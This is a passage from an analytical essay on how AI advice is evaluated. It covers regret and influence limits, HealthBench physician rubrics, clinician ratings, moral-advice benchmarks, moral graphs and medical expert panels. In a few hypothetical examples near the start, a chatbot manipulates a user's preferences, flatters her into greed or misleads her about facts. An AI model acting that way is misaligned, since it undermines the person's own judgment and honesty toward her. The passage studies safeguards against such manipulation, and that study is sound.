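D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end. It is high if she would then prefer that events had gone differently in some readily available way. The score must stay within a tolerance that someone sets in advance.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure dissatisfaction, but one simple way is to compare ratings. Suppose Ruth took job B after talking to the chatbot. At the end date, she rates two lives out of ten: the one she has with B and the one she thinks she would have had with A. D_refl is the number of points by which A's rating exceeds B's, or zero if it doesn't, and the tolerance is 1.

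| End date (T) | Rating of B | Rating of A | D_refl | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7 | 5 | 0 | yes |
| One year | 4 | 8 | 4 | no |
| Five years | 8 | 6 | 0 | yes |

After a month Ruth is enjoying the money, after a year she is exhausted, and after five years she has a promotion and is used to the hours. The chatbot's conversation with her is the same in every row, but it passes, fails and passes again because Ruth has changed each time she judges it. The formula uses only her last judgment. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the condition depends on the date, and say they chose a fixed end for simplicity.

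Kanwal and Tran mention judging over a period of time as an alternative. The average over Ruth's three dates is about 1.3, so the conversation would fail. If we add a fourth date, ten years on, and she is still content, the average drops to 1 and the conversation passes. Averaging makes any single date less important, but someone still has to choose the period. They also discuss an approach from earlier research by Carroll and colleagues, which requires an AI to do at least as well as inaction, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, so a cautious AI would often do nothing.

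If the chatbot has made Ruth care so much about money that she never regrets job B, D_refl is zero whatever dates are chosen. Kanwal and Tran try to prevent this with a separate limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as very little intervention by the AI, and cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps. Suppose that after a year Ruth would have rated the importance of money at 5 out of 10 without the chatbot, and rates it at 8 with it. That gap of 3 would break a cap of 2, however happy she is. They also require that the AI not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences. This would rule out misleading her about train fares.

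The limit on influence is a sensible addition, but it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A chatbot that talked Ruth out of her father's contempt for people who go home at five might change her as much as one that flattered her into greed. Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system, and they accept that little or no intervention is the wrong comparison when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They present all these settings as open questions that involve value judgments. Until someone answers them, a developer testing a chatbot could choose an end date one month after the conversation and never learn what Ruth thinks once she is exhausted.

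## AI systems graded by clinicians, ethicists and their own users

Developers choosing between two versions of a chatbot usually can't wait a year to see how its advice turned out, so when users' health or values are at stake, they often ask experts to grade the replies. These experts do much the same job as the tasters who ranked the strawberry jams, except that many of them write down in advance what a good reply should contain, and another AI system grades the replies.

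### Physicians' checklists

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how AI models handle conversations about health. It built the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests for AI models. The physicians listed kinds of situations, and a language model turned these into most of the 5,000 conversations. Physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation, a list of things a reply should or shouldn't do. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar test for Chinese clinical practice, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

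Each rubric criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In an invented example, a rubric is used to score a chatbot's reply to Ruth, who has slept badly for a month and asks which sleeping pill to buy.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what other medicines she takes | +8 | no |
| Tells her to see a doctor if the problem continues | +5 | yes |
| Explains habits that help people sleep | +4 | yes |
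| Names a pill without mentioning side effects | −6 | yes |

The reply earns 3 of 17 possible points, or 18%. If it had also asked about her medicines, it would have scored 65%, despite still naming a pill without a warning. In this kind of scoring, good features can make up for bad ones.

The physicians choose the criteria and their weights, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges whether a reply meets each criterion. Ruth may care more about one good night's sleep before an interview than about better habits, but she has no way to express that preference in this rubric. A language model wrote most of the conversations, so there is usually no real user to ask.

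OpenAI also had physicians do some of the grading, to check GPT-4.1's grades against theirs. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 of the physicians using 34 criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether the same reply met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they said yes 77% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.36. OpenAI reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, about the same as between physicians and GPT-4.1. This is lower than the 77.5% agreement in the 2026 analysis, probably because OpenAI used a measure that gives the rarer "no" verdicts as much weight as the "yes" verdicts.

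Most of the variation in verdicts, 81.8%, depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences in how strict the physicians were for only 2.4%. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was unclear, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where neither was a problem. Perhaps each physician filled the gaps by imagining a different patient. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the disagreement. No physician saw the same case twice, so it is unknown whether each would have given the same verdict again.

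Borgohain and Mariathas also had three language models sort the criteria into matters of fact, procedure and value. The models classed about 70% as matters of value, though their labels agreed only moderately. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria with more value-laden wording. So even a medical checklist depends heavily on opinions about how a good adviser behaves, as well as on medical knowledge.

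### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

These opinions matter even more when a user seems suicidal or delusional, or depends heavily on the chatbot for company. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare an updated GPT-5 with earlier models. An automated grader also scored the updated model and the previous GPT-5 on separate sets of difficult conversations.

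| Kind of conversation | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated grader: acceptable replies, previous GPT-5 | Automated grader: acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability and says that measuring disagreement helps it see where professional opinions differ.

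The clinicians' ratings are better evidence of improvement than the automated scores. The automated scores measure whether replies follow OpenAI's "taxonomies", detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour that the company reviews with outside experts. OpenAI also uses these guides to teach the model, so the model should score well even if the guides are wrong. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and many of them had helped to shape the desired behaviour.

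Clinicians clearly have authority on whether a reply might encourage a suicide, but less on how much time a person should spend talking to a chatbot. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people, and the model answers that it wants to add to what people give him, not replace them. Most clinicians would probably approve of that answer, but a shy man who enjoys his evenings with a chatbot may want less from other people than his clinician would. A short exchange also doesn't show whether he is neglecting anything he values.

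Developers sometimes also consult users' preferences. In a later test of "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them in everyday chats. This suggests that the summaries don't worsen ordinary conversations, but a test on everyday chats can't show whether they help people in danger.

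### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues looked more closely at why clinicians disagree. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising on other examples. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

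The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three sets of scores raised these figures to 0.223 and 0.556. Values below 0.40 are poor on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use.

The psychiatrists gave their reasons in interviews. Expert A, who gave the highest scores overall, asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and not try again. Expert C, the strictest, thought a reply that suited one cultural community might be completely wrong for another.

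The psychiatrists' reasons for their boundaries scores fit those scores very well, even though people can be mistaken about why they judged as they did, as the research on jams and posters suggested. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A scored 4 for boundaries.

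Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion wouldn't resolve such differences, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care. A more exact rubric could have made the scores match by stating whether a reply must include the reminder, but A and C would still have disagreed about whether that rule was a good one. This may partly explain why HealthBench's physicians differed so little in strictness. They were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not whether the criterion belonged in the rubric.

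The evidence for three consistent philosophies is weaker on harm. Jafari and colleagues say 5 is the best score on every scale, but later read C's high harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) as a sign that C saw the most danger. If 5 was the best score, C thought the replies were almost harmless, which fits badly with their description of C as the psychiatrist most worried about harm.

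They also emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but in their own figures disagreement was slightly greater for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three by 0.60 points for hallucinations and for suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 for ADHD. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed to a similar degree across topics, though somewhat more about the most dangerous ones.

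With only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, the study can't show how common each view is. Low correlations may also partly reflect how similar the replies were, since it is hard to rank replies that all deserve nearly the same score. But the psychiatrists doubted that a single reply could have a correct score. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Expert A pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine may comfort them now and delay treatment for years.

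### Moral advice

An objective test is even harder to define for moral advice than for medical advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

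Here members of the public judged the model's advice against an expert's. Their ratings show that people find the model's advice at least as convincing as a professional's, which matters if they are going to follow it. The ratings would be evidence that the advice was better only if we had reason to think these readers could recognise good advice. Hume thought a good judge needed practice, and we would want to know how much these readers had. They were also judging advice to strangers, and would not have to live with the strangers' decisions.

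MoReBench, also from 2025, uses criteria written by philosophers to judge models' responses to 1,000 moral scenarios. The more than 23,000 criteria cover what a model should consider, how it weighs competing considerations and whether its advice is practical. The model doesn't have to reach a particular verdict. Suppose Ruth accepts job A by telephone, then gets an offer for job B and asks whether she may back out of A. A philosopher's rubric might give credit for mentioning her promise, her debts and the other applicants A has turned away. A reply could get full marks whether it advised her to keep her word or to withdraw at once.

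This is a sensible way to use philosophers, who often disagree about verdicts. A high score shows that the model identified what the philosophers thought relevant and reasoned about it in ways they approve of, but not that Ruth should take the advice. A model could mention her promise, her debts and the other applicants and still weigh them badly by her standards. The philosophers also chose which considerations deserved credit, and someone with different moral or religious views might have chosen others.

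### Who writes the criteria

Who writes a rubric can change it a great deal. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write criteria for AI advice in these two fields. Five language models did the same. Everyone wrote criteria after reading a request for advice, then revised or added to them after seeing three AI replies.

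For a question about breakfast, one dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein, while a lay user wanted a list of every ingredient. Lay users generally cared more about cost, plain language and layout, and the models mostly restated requirements already in the request. Before seeing any replies, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring the AI to ask the user follow-up questions, whereas the lay users and the models wrote none. The experts' rubrics therefore did more to make the AI find out about the user's own circumstances, which lay users apparently didn't think to demand.

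The experts' criteria sometimes contradicted the models'. One model's criteria included explaining how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after one step so that the student could try it, but a model's criteria included the remaining steps. A model that graded replies by its own criteria could therefore reward what a teacher was trying to prevent.

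Seeing the replies also changed people's criteria. Dietitians wrote no criteria about visual layout at first, but added an average of 1.4 afterwards. All three groups began to ask for features that the replies already had. Some of this is learning, since people notice what they want when they see it. But people who write a rubric just after reading one model's replies may come to expect its style, and a different model could then lose points for being unfamiliar. With so few participants, the averages are only a rough guide to how dietitians and lay users in general would differ.

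### Asking participants which value is wiser

A developer could also let a large group of people work out the standard together. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed a way to do this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion.

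A chatbot first interviews each participant about how an AI should answer such a question. If a participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what they would pay attention to in that situation. It then turns the answer into a short description of a value. Participants next read stories, written by a language model, about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and they say whether that person has become wiser. When enough participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. In the resulting network, called a moral graph, values with many incoming arrows rank highest.

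The result can differ from an ordinary vote. Suppose 60 of 100 participants start with the value of reminding a religious woman of her church's teaching, and 40 with helping her explore what her faith means to her. The first value would win a vote. But if 70 of the 100, including many of the 60, say that moving from the first value to the second makes a person wiser, the graph ranks the second higher.

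In the trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although no one had named these people as experts in advance.

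Like Mill's test, the method relies on comparisons between two values instead of counting supporters of each. But Mill's judges had experienced both pleasures, while a participant here may only have read a story about someone else's change. A well-written story about growing wiser could make almost any change sound like progress. Showing half the participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change would reveal how much the writing matters. The high approval figures don't rule out this influence, since participants can be swayed by the stories and still think the procedure is fair. If most participants think Ruth's value is unwise, the graph will also rank it low even if it suits her life.

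### What studies of reflection aids measure

Reflection aids raise the question of standards most directly, because they are supposed to improve a person's own thinking. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans. Participants read about a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

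The main outcome was discussion quality, measured by the Discourse Quality Index. Scores on this index are higher when participants justify their positions, respect other groups and counterarguments, and try to find agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher, and about 62% of them did better than the typical group that had watched the video. Written reflection gave no clear benefit. The chatbot's advantage appeared only in groups whose members had started with opposing views.

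The language model Gemma 4 acted as the chatbot and also scored the discussions. Participants may have picked up ways of arguing from the chatbot that the model tends to reward. Li and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with those of a second model and with human judgments of 108 messages, which makes this less of a worry. Using a different model as the main scorer would have avoided the problem.

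Li and colleagues didn't use experts or an imagined, better-informed participant to decide which policy views were right, and they say they don't treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself. After the reflection stage, 30.1% of the chatbot group had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and in the same average direction. They take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't steer people overall. It is reasonable evidence against a push towards one side, but pushes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

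The index contains an ideal taken from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue in public. It concerns how people argue, so someone can meet it perfectly while defending a policy she will later regret supporting. It also suits some decisions better than others. "I'd hate that" might be all Ruth needs to say about fifty-hour weeks, but it would be a poor contribution to a debate about facial recognition.

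Participants can also supply the standard themselves, as in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025). Its system learns what a person means by a value so that it can judge an AI agent's behaviour on their behalf. In the first of two studies, 21 people watched a simple computer character pick apples and collect rubbish among its neighbours' orchards, and explained when it was being respectful. The system, which used the older model GPT-3.5, guessed which features mattered to them, suggested others and asked for their reactions. Each person then labelled 50 scenes as respectful or not, and the researchers measured how well the system predicted those labels for scenes it hadn't learned from.

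Guessing would have scored 50%. The reflective system scored 68%, and a version that collected people's explanations without the conversation scored 59%. In the second study, where nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, the two systems scored 65% and 53%. A simple statistical model trained on 30 of a person's own answers scored 79% in that study, although it needed far more examples.

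Using each person's own labels makes sense because people disagreed about what respect meant. One participant cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while others considered as many as seven features. Agreement between participants had a kappa of 0.336, and a model trained on everyone's labels together did no better than guessing.

But participants labelled the scenes after the conversation, and Blair and colleagues found in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed some people's definitions of respect. If the system asks a man whether clearing up rubbish matters, and he starts to count it as respectful, it will predict his labels better partly because it supplied the idea. The version without the conversation had to predict the same labels without information about that suggestion. The comparison therefore can't show how much of what the system learned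 about people's values came from its own suggestions.

Both experiments ended with the session, so neither shows whether people still held their new views a month later or were glad they had changed their minds. Luettgau and colleagues, by contrast, followed up with users of their advice chatbot a few weeks later. Blair and colleagues could ask people to label the scenes before the conversation, straight afterwards and a month later, and compare them with a group that had no conversation. If people went back to their first labels, the system had probably influenced them only briefly, but if they kept the new ones, the researchers would still need to find out why.

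## Whose standards the stand-ins carry

Blair and colleagues let each participant define respect, but their system's suggestions changed some of the definitions. So other people's ideas can enter a standard even when it consists entirely of a person's own answers, and they enter more easily when someone else does the judging. The table below compares the main cases. "Values held fixed" means the values, or traits standing in for them, that stayed the same when researchers moved from a person's actual choice to the supposedly better one.

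| Case | Who judged | Who chose the judges | Values held fixed | Information supplied | Could anyone check it against the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry jams | Trained tasters | *Consumer Reports* | The tasters' own | The taste of each jam | Not in this study, but the poster study asked about satisfaction |
| Fictional cars | Experimenters counting good points | The experimenters | Equal weight for every feature | Twelve facts about each car | Yes, in later studies that asked for personal weights |
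| Aspirin | Pharmacists and physicians, through their purchases | Bronnenberg and colleagues | The experts' tastes, which the economists assumed other shoppers share | Professional knowledge | No |
| Sugary drinks | A regression | Allcott and colleagues, who used dietitians as the benchmark | Reported tastes and concern for health | A dietitian's test score, plus perfect self-control | No |
| Correct votes (survey) | A formula using better-informed voters' views of the candidates | Lau and Redlawsk | The voter's party and opinions | The candidates' positions | Partly, in the mock campaigns |
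| Simulated informed votes | Well-informed people with similar traits | Bartels | Income, age, religion and similar traits | Whatever informed people know | No |
| Deliberative polls | The participants | The organisers, by random sampling | None | A booklet, experts and other participants | Yes, the final answers are their own |
| Rules of choice | The participants | Nielsen and Rehbeck | None, since people could drop a rule | The conflict between a rule and a choice | Yes |
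| Patients who cannot speak | A relative | The patient or the law | The patient's, as the relative understands them | The prognosis and the relative's memories | Only with people who can still answer |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI's model of the person | The programmers | The person's wishes about who to become | Facts known to the AI, and faster thinking | No, nobody has built it |
| HealthBench | Physicians writing criteria, and GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | The physicians' own | The conversation | Usually not, for lack of a real user |
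| Moral graph | The participants | Klingefjord and colleagues, by sampling | None | Stories written by a language model | Partly, by asking if people felt represented |
| Learning what respect means | Each participant | Blair and colleagues | None | A chatbot's questions and suggestions | Yes, but only after the conversation |

Even when people judged for themselves, someone else wrote the booklet, the stories or the chatbot's suggestions. Researchers who held a person's values fixed first had to decide which of her traits and opinions counted as values.

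### Choosing the judges for a medical panel

Whoever sets up an expert panel can influence its verdict before the rating starts. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared how different groups of doctors rate the same cases. RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in the 1980s. They wanted to measure how often doctors performed procedures that patients didn't need, and later how often doctors failed to offer procedures that they did need. Randomised trials rarely cover the full range of patients doctors see, so the method combines the evidence with experts' judgment.

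*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how expert panels judge when a medical procedure is appropriate. Researchers review the evidence on the procedure and list hundreds or even thousands of kinds of patient, distinguished by symptoms, medical history and test results. They recruit between seven and fifteen experts, often from names that medical societies put forward. Working alone, each expert rates the procedure for every kind of patient from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The experts then meet for a day or two, see how the others voted, discuss their differences and rate everything again individually. Nobody presses them to agree. A median of 7 or more makes the procedure appropriate for that kind of patient, and a median of 3 or less makes it inappropriate. The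 procedure is rated uncertain if the median falls in between or if the panel is sharply divided, whatever the median.

The experts all read the same evidence, but to rate a procedure they must also weigh pain, anxiety, time off work and the risk of death against each other, and decide when the benefit is large enough to make the procedure "worth doing". They do this for an average patient, so a man who dreads surgery gets the same rating as one who can no longer bear his chest pain.

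A panel's membership can change its result. Suppose that on a panel of nine, three surgeons rate an operation 8, 8 and 7, and six other doctors rate it 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 4. The median is 6, so the operation is classed as uncertain. If two more surgeons, who rate it 8 and 7, replace the doctor who gave it a 4 and one who gave it a 5, the median rises to 7 and the operation is classed as appropriate, even though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new.

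Real specialists differ in this way. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, reanalysed a panel's ratings of surgery for a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 kinds of patient, the three vascular surgeons, who perform this operation, rated its appropriateness 5.1 on average, while the six other doctors averaged 4.5. For how necessary the operation was in 221 of these cases, the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the others 5.8.

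*Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) compared how surgeons and cardiologists rated bypass surgery and angioplasty, two treatments for narrowed heart arteries. Cardiologists usually perform angioplasty, which widens the artery from inside. Surgeons rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than cardiologists did, depending on the patient's condition, and bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher.

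Each group favoured its own kind of treatment. Doctors may know best what their own procedure can achieve, or they may have come to care most about the results it produces. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. Fitch and colleagues recommend mixing specialties, which stops one group from dominating, but a patient then gets a blend of several professions' priorities. They also advise organisers to avoid people with rigid views, which probably makes for a better meeting but lets the organisers decide which views are rigid.

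The differences between countries look even larger. In *Diagnosis and Treatment of Coronary Disease* (1988), Brook, Kosecoff and colleagues asked an American panel and a British panel to rate the same possible reasons for bypass surgery and for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They then applied the ratings to patients who had already had these procedures.

| Share judged inappropriate | American panel | British panel |
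|---|---|---|
| Angiography, one group of patients | 17% | 42% |
| Angiography, another group | 27% | 60% |
| Bypass surgery | 13% | 35% |

The two panels ranked the cases in roughly the same order, but the British doctors were stricter overall and gave more weight to a patient's symptoms and how much medical treatment he had received.

Nationality may not explain the whole gap. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) drew three panels at random from one list of experts for each of two procedures. The share of actual cases that counted as inappropriate could still double from one panel to another. The British shares were 2.2 to 2.7 times the American ones, so much of that difference might have appeared between two panels from the same country. Bernstein and colleagues, whose 13 panelists came from five European countries,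 found no consistent national pattern except that the Spanish doctors rated angioplasty higher for three of four conditions. With only two or three panelists per country, they could have missed a real difference. The evidence that specialty affects ratings is more consistent.

### Filling the gaps with one's own preferences

A judge who knows little about a person may fill the gaps with their own preferences. Relatives often do this when they predict a patient's wishes, and *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) found something similar in people who could restrict a stranger's options.

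Participants saw three options that each paid some money today and some in six months, with options that paid more today paying less in total. They decided which options a later participant could choose from. When one option paid nothing today and 15 later, 15% of participants withheld the option of 2 today and 9 later, and 31% withheld 4 today and 2 later. They could have expressed disapproval without removing these options, by writing a message advising against them. Most believed their restrictions helped.

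Participants who were patient with their own money imposed more patience on others. They seemed to be holding strangers to their own ideals. People who regretted taking the early money and wanted to protect others from the same mistake would have produced the opposite pattern, but Ambuehl and colleagues found little sign of it. Participants imposed slightly more patience when all the payments lay in the future, so the temptation of immediate cash wasn't their main worry. They also wrongly assumed that other people would choose much as they would, so the patient participants didn't expect their stricter limits to constrain people any more often than the impatient ones expected theirs to.

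They gave some weight to what the other person wanted, and imposed much less patience on people who said they were content to be impatient than on people who were unhappy about being impatient. So part of the problem may be that they lacked information about the person.

The same participants gave their views on public policies in a neighbouring country, and lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising its alcohol tax. Ambuehl and colleagues also mention research on financial advisers who steer clients towards the investments the advisers choose for themselves. But the physicians in Ubel's experiment tended to recommend operations they wouldn't have chosen for themselves, so projection doesn't explain all professional advice.

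### Which wish is really hers?

More information about what a person wants doesn't help much if it supports conflicting answers. A woman might want a cola at the cinema on Friday and wish on Sunday that she drank less of it. A judge who knows all this may still ask which wish is really hers, and the answer seems to depend partly on the judge's own standards.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people about the "true self", the deepest part of someone's character. Participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad, and their own moral values affected where they saw it. For example, when a man was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong, liberals were more likely to see his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief.

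Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about someone "different from you in almost every way" whose behaviour had changed, and judged how far the change reflected that person's true self. Again, participants saw more of the true self in changes that matched their own politics. Partial eta squared for this effect, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that one factor explains after setting the other factors aside, was 0.04 in the original study and 0.35 in the replication. Replications usually find smaller effects, so the size of the effect is in doubt, though not its direction. One reviewer, whose comments appear with Chambers (2025), *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, pointed out that participants had stated their politics first and might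 have tried to answer consistently, but doubted that this could explain such strong effects.

This matters for any stand-in that starts from a person's values, because judges also have to decide what those values are. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports five experiments in which belief in a virtuous true self changed people's views about what someone valued and whether he was weak-willed. A career adviser who admires thrift may feel sure that the real Ruth wants to clear her debts, while another who admires family life feels just as sure that she wants to be home by six. Both would say they were applying her values. They would have better evidence than the experiments' participants, who had only a short description, but they would still have to choose between two things she wants.

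### Two lists of improvements for Ruth

This can happen even if nobody misreads Ruth. Suppose two careful people agree on everything about her, including that she lies awake worrying about her debts and that Job B would clear them in two years. They only have to decide how to idealize her. One imagines her with more facts, while the other imagines her with the same additional facts and less anxiety.

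Suppose that, once Ruth has the facts, she rates job A 3 out of 10 for dealing with her debts and 9 for free time, and job B 9 for debts and 3 for free time. The two idealized versions of her differ only in how much the debts matter to them.

| Idealization | Weight on debts | Weight on free time | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More facts | 8 | 5 | 69 | 87 |
| More facts and less anxiety | 4 | 5 | 57 | 51 |

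The first list favours B and the second favours A, and both lists are defensible. Anxiety can make a manageable debt look like a disaster, which is a reason to remove the anxiety. But it can also reflect how much Ruth hates owing money, in which case removing it takes away one of her values. We can't tell from the facts about the jobs which is happening, and someone who has always been calm about money may find it easier to call the anxiety an error.

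As a second step, Railton would ask the calm Ruth what she wants for the actual Ruth, who will keep lying awake until she has paid off her debts. The calm Ruth might prefer A for herself and still recommend B for the actual Ruth.

Similar choices affect real policies. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the best soda tax fell by about 30% when they improved only the imagined shoppers' knowledge, not their self-control.

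### Why Ruth should still listen to experts

Ruth would be foolish to ignore the career advisers because of all this. They may have watched hundreds of people take jobs like B, and she has watched none. Similarly, the RAND/UCLA panels began with a concern that medicine had become so complex that some patients missed procedures they needed while others had ones they didn't. Robert Brook, who helped develop the method, later cited a British study that found both problems in heart treatment. A patient could hardly have discovered that alone.

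Some preferences also rest on plain error, and the judge's values then make little difference. A pharmacist and an economist would both tell the shopper who thinks Bayer contains a stronger drug that she is wrong. Even the surgeons' preference for their own operations matters mostly in borderline cases. If a patient wants an operation that surgeons and other doctors all rate 1 or 2 for someone like him, he has probably misunderstood what it would do.

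Letting Ruth's own preference stand, whatever anyone else thinks, also applies a standard, one that favours whatever she happens to want at the moment. Her wish for B may come partly from her father's remarks about people who go home at five, or from a chatbot that kept mentioning salary. If we refuse to question that wish, we let her choice depend on whichever influences came first, and we can't say that she would be better off knowing the correct train fares.

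### Changing the judges

One remedy is to let the person choose her own judges. This doesn't seem to make the judges more accurate, at least in medicine, where surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those chosen by law. But choosing a judge gives the judge some authority. If Ruth asks her sister for advice, she has reason to take the answer seriously even if another adviser has a slightly better record. She would do well to choose before she knows what her sister thinks, since otherwise she can look for someone who agrees with her.

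Another option is to find judges who share the person's values. Projection would then do much less harm, because a patient adviser who applies her own standards to other patient people will mostly give them what they want. Ruth could look for people who care about money and free time as much as she does, have worked in both kinds of job, and can tell her which they preferred.

To find judges who share her values, she has to know what those values are, and she may have wanted advice because she didn't. People can also give the same answers on a questionnaire and differ on the point that matters, such as how much they mind being in debt. Even a perfect match would be a problem, because the judges would share her father's contempt for short working days and never question it.

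It may be easier to tell the judges more about the person. Participants in the paternalism experiment relaxed their restrictions for people who were content to be impatient, so judges can set aside some of their own preferences when they know someone else's. Career advisers who had read Ruth's account of her priorities would probably serve her better than advisers who had seen only her salary and qualifications. They could still disagree about which of her priorities was the real one.

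Experts could also supply only facts. In *Appropriateness of Care*, McClellan and Brook (1992) tested a version of this on carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears an artery in the neck to prevent strokes. A RAND panel had already rated how appropriate the operation was for various kinds of patient. For 45 of these, McClellan and Brook asked the same experts to estimate the probability of specific outcomes. They then derived new ratings from the estimates and compared them with the panel's original ratings.

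If experts supply the probabilities but not the verdict, the patient's own preferences can settle the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has a 12% chance of a stroke over the next five years. An operation would lower this to 6%, but it carries a 3% risk of causing a stroke immediately. If she cares only about her total risk, she should have the operation, because it lowers that risk from 12% to 9%. If her granddaughter is getting married next month and she would hate to miss it, she may reasonably wait. A surgeon can estimate all three percentages very well without knowing how much the wedding matters to her.

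Fitch and colleagues suggest a different division of labour, in which doctors judge whether a treatment is effective and patients and payers join the discussion afterwards. But by then the doctors have combined the benefits and harms into a single rating, using their own weights. A patient who sees only a rating of 6 can't separate the benefits from the harms and weigh them herself.

For people who can still decide, limiting experts to facts seems the best of these remedies, because facts are what experts know most about. It can't help an unconscious patient, who needs someone else to weigh the outcomes, so the patient's own choice of judge matters more in that case. Even experts limited to facts have to decide which outcomes to estimate. A singer facing an operation on her neck may care most about her voice, which might not be on the surgeons' list. It would be better to ask her what she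 wants to know before asking the experts for estimates.

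## What disagreement among judges does to a reference standard

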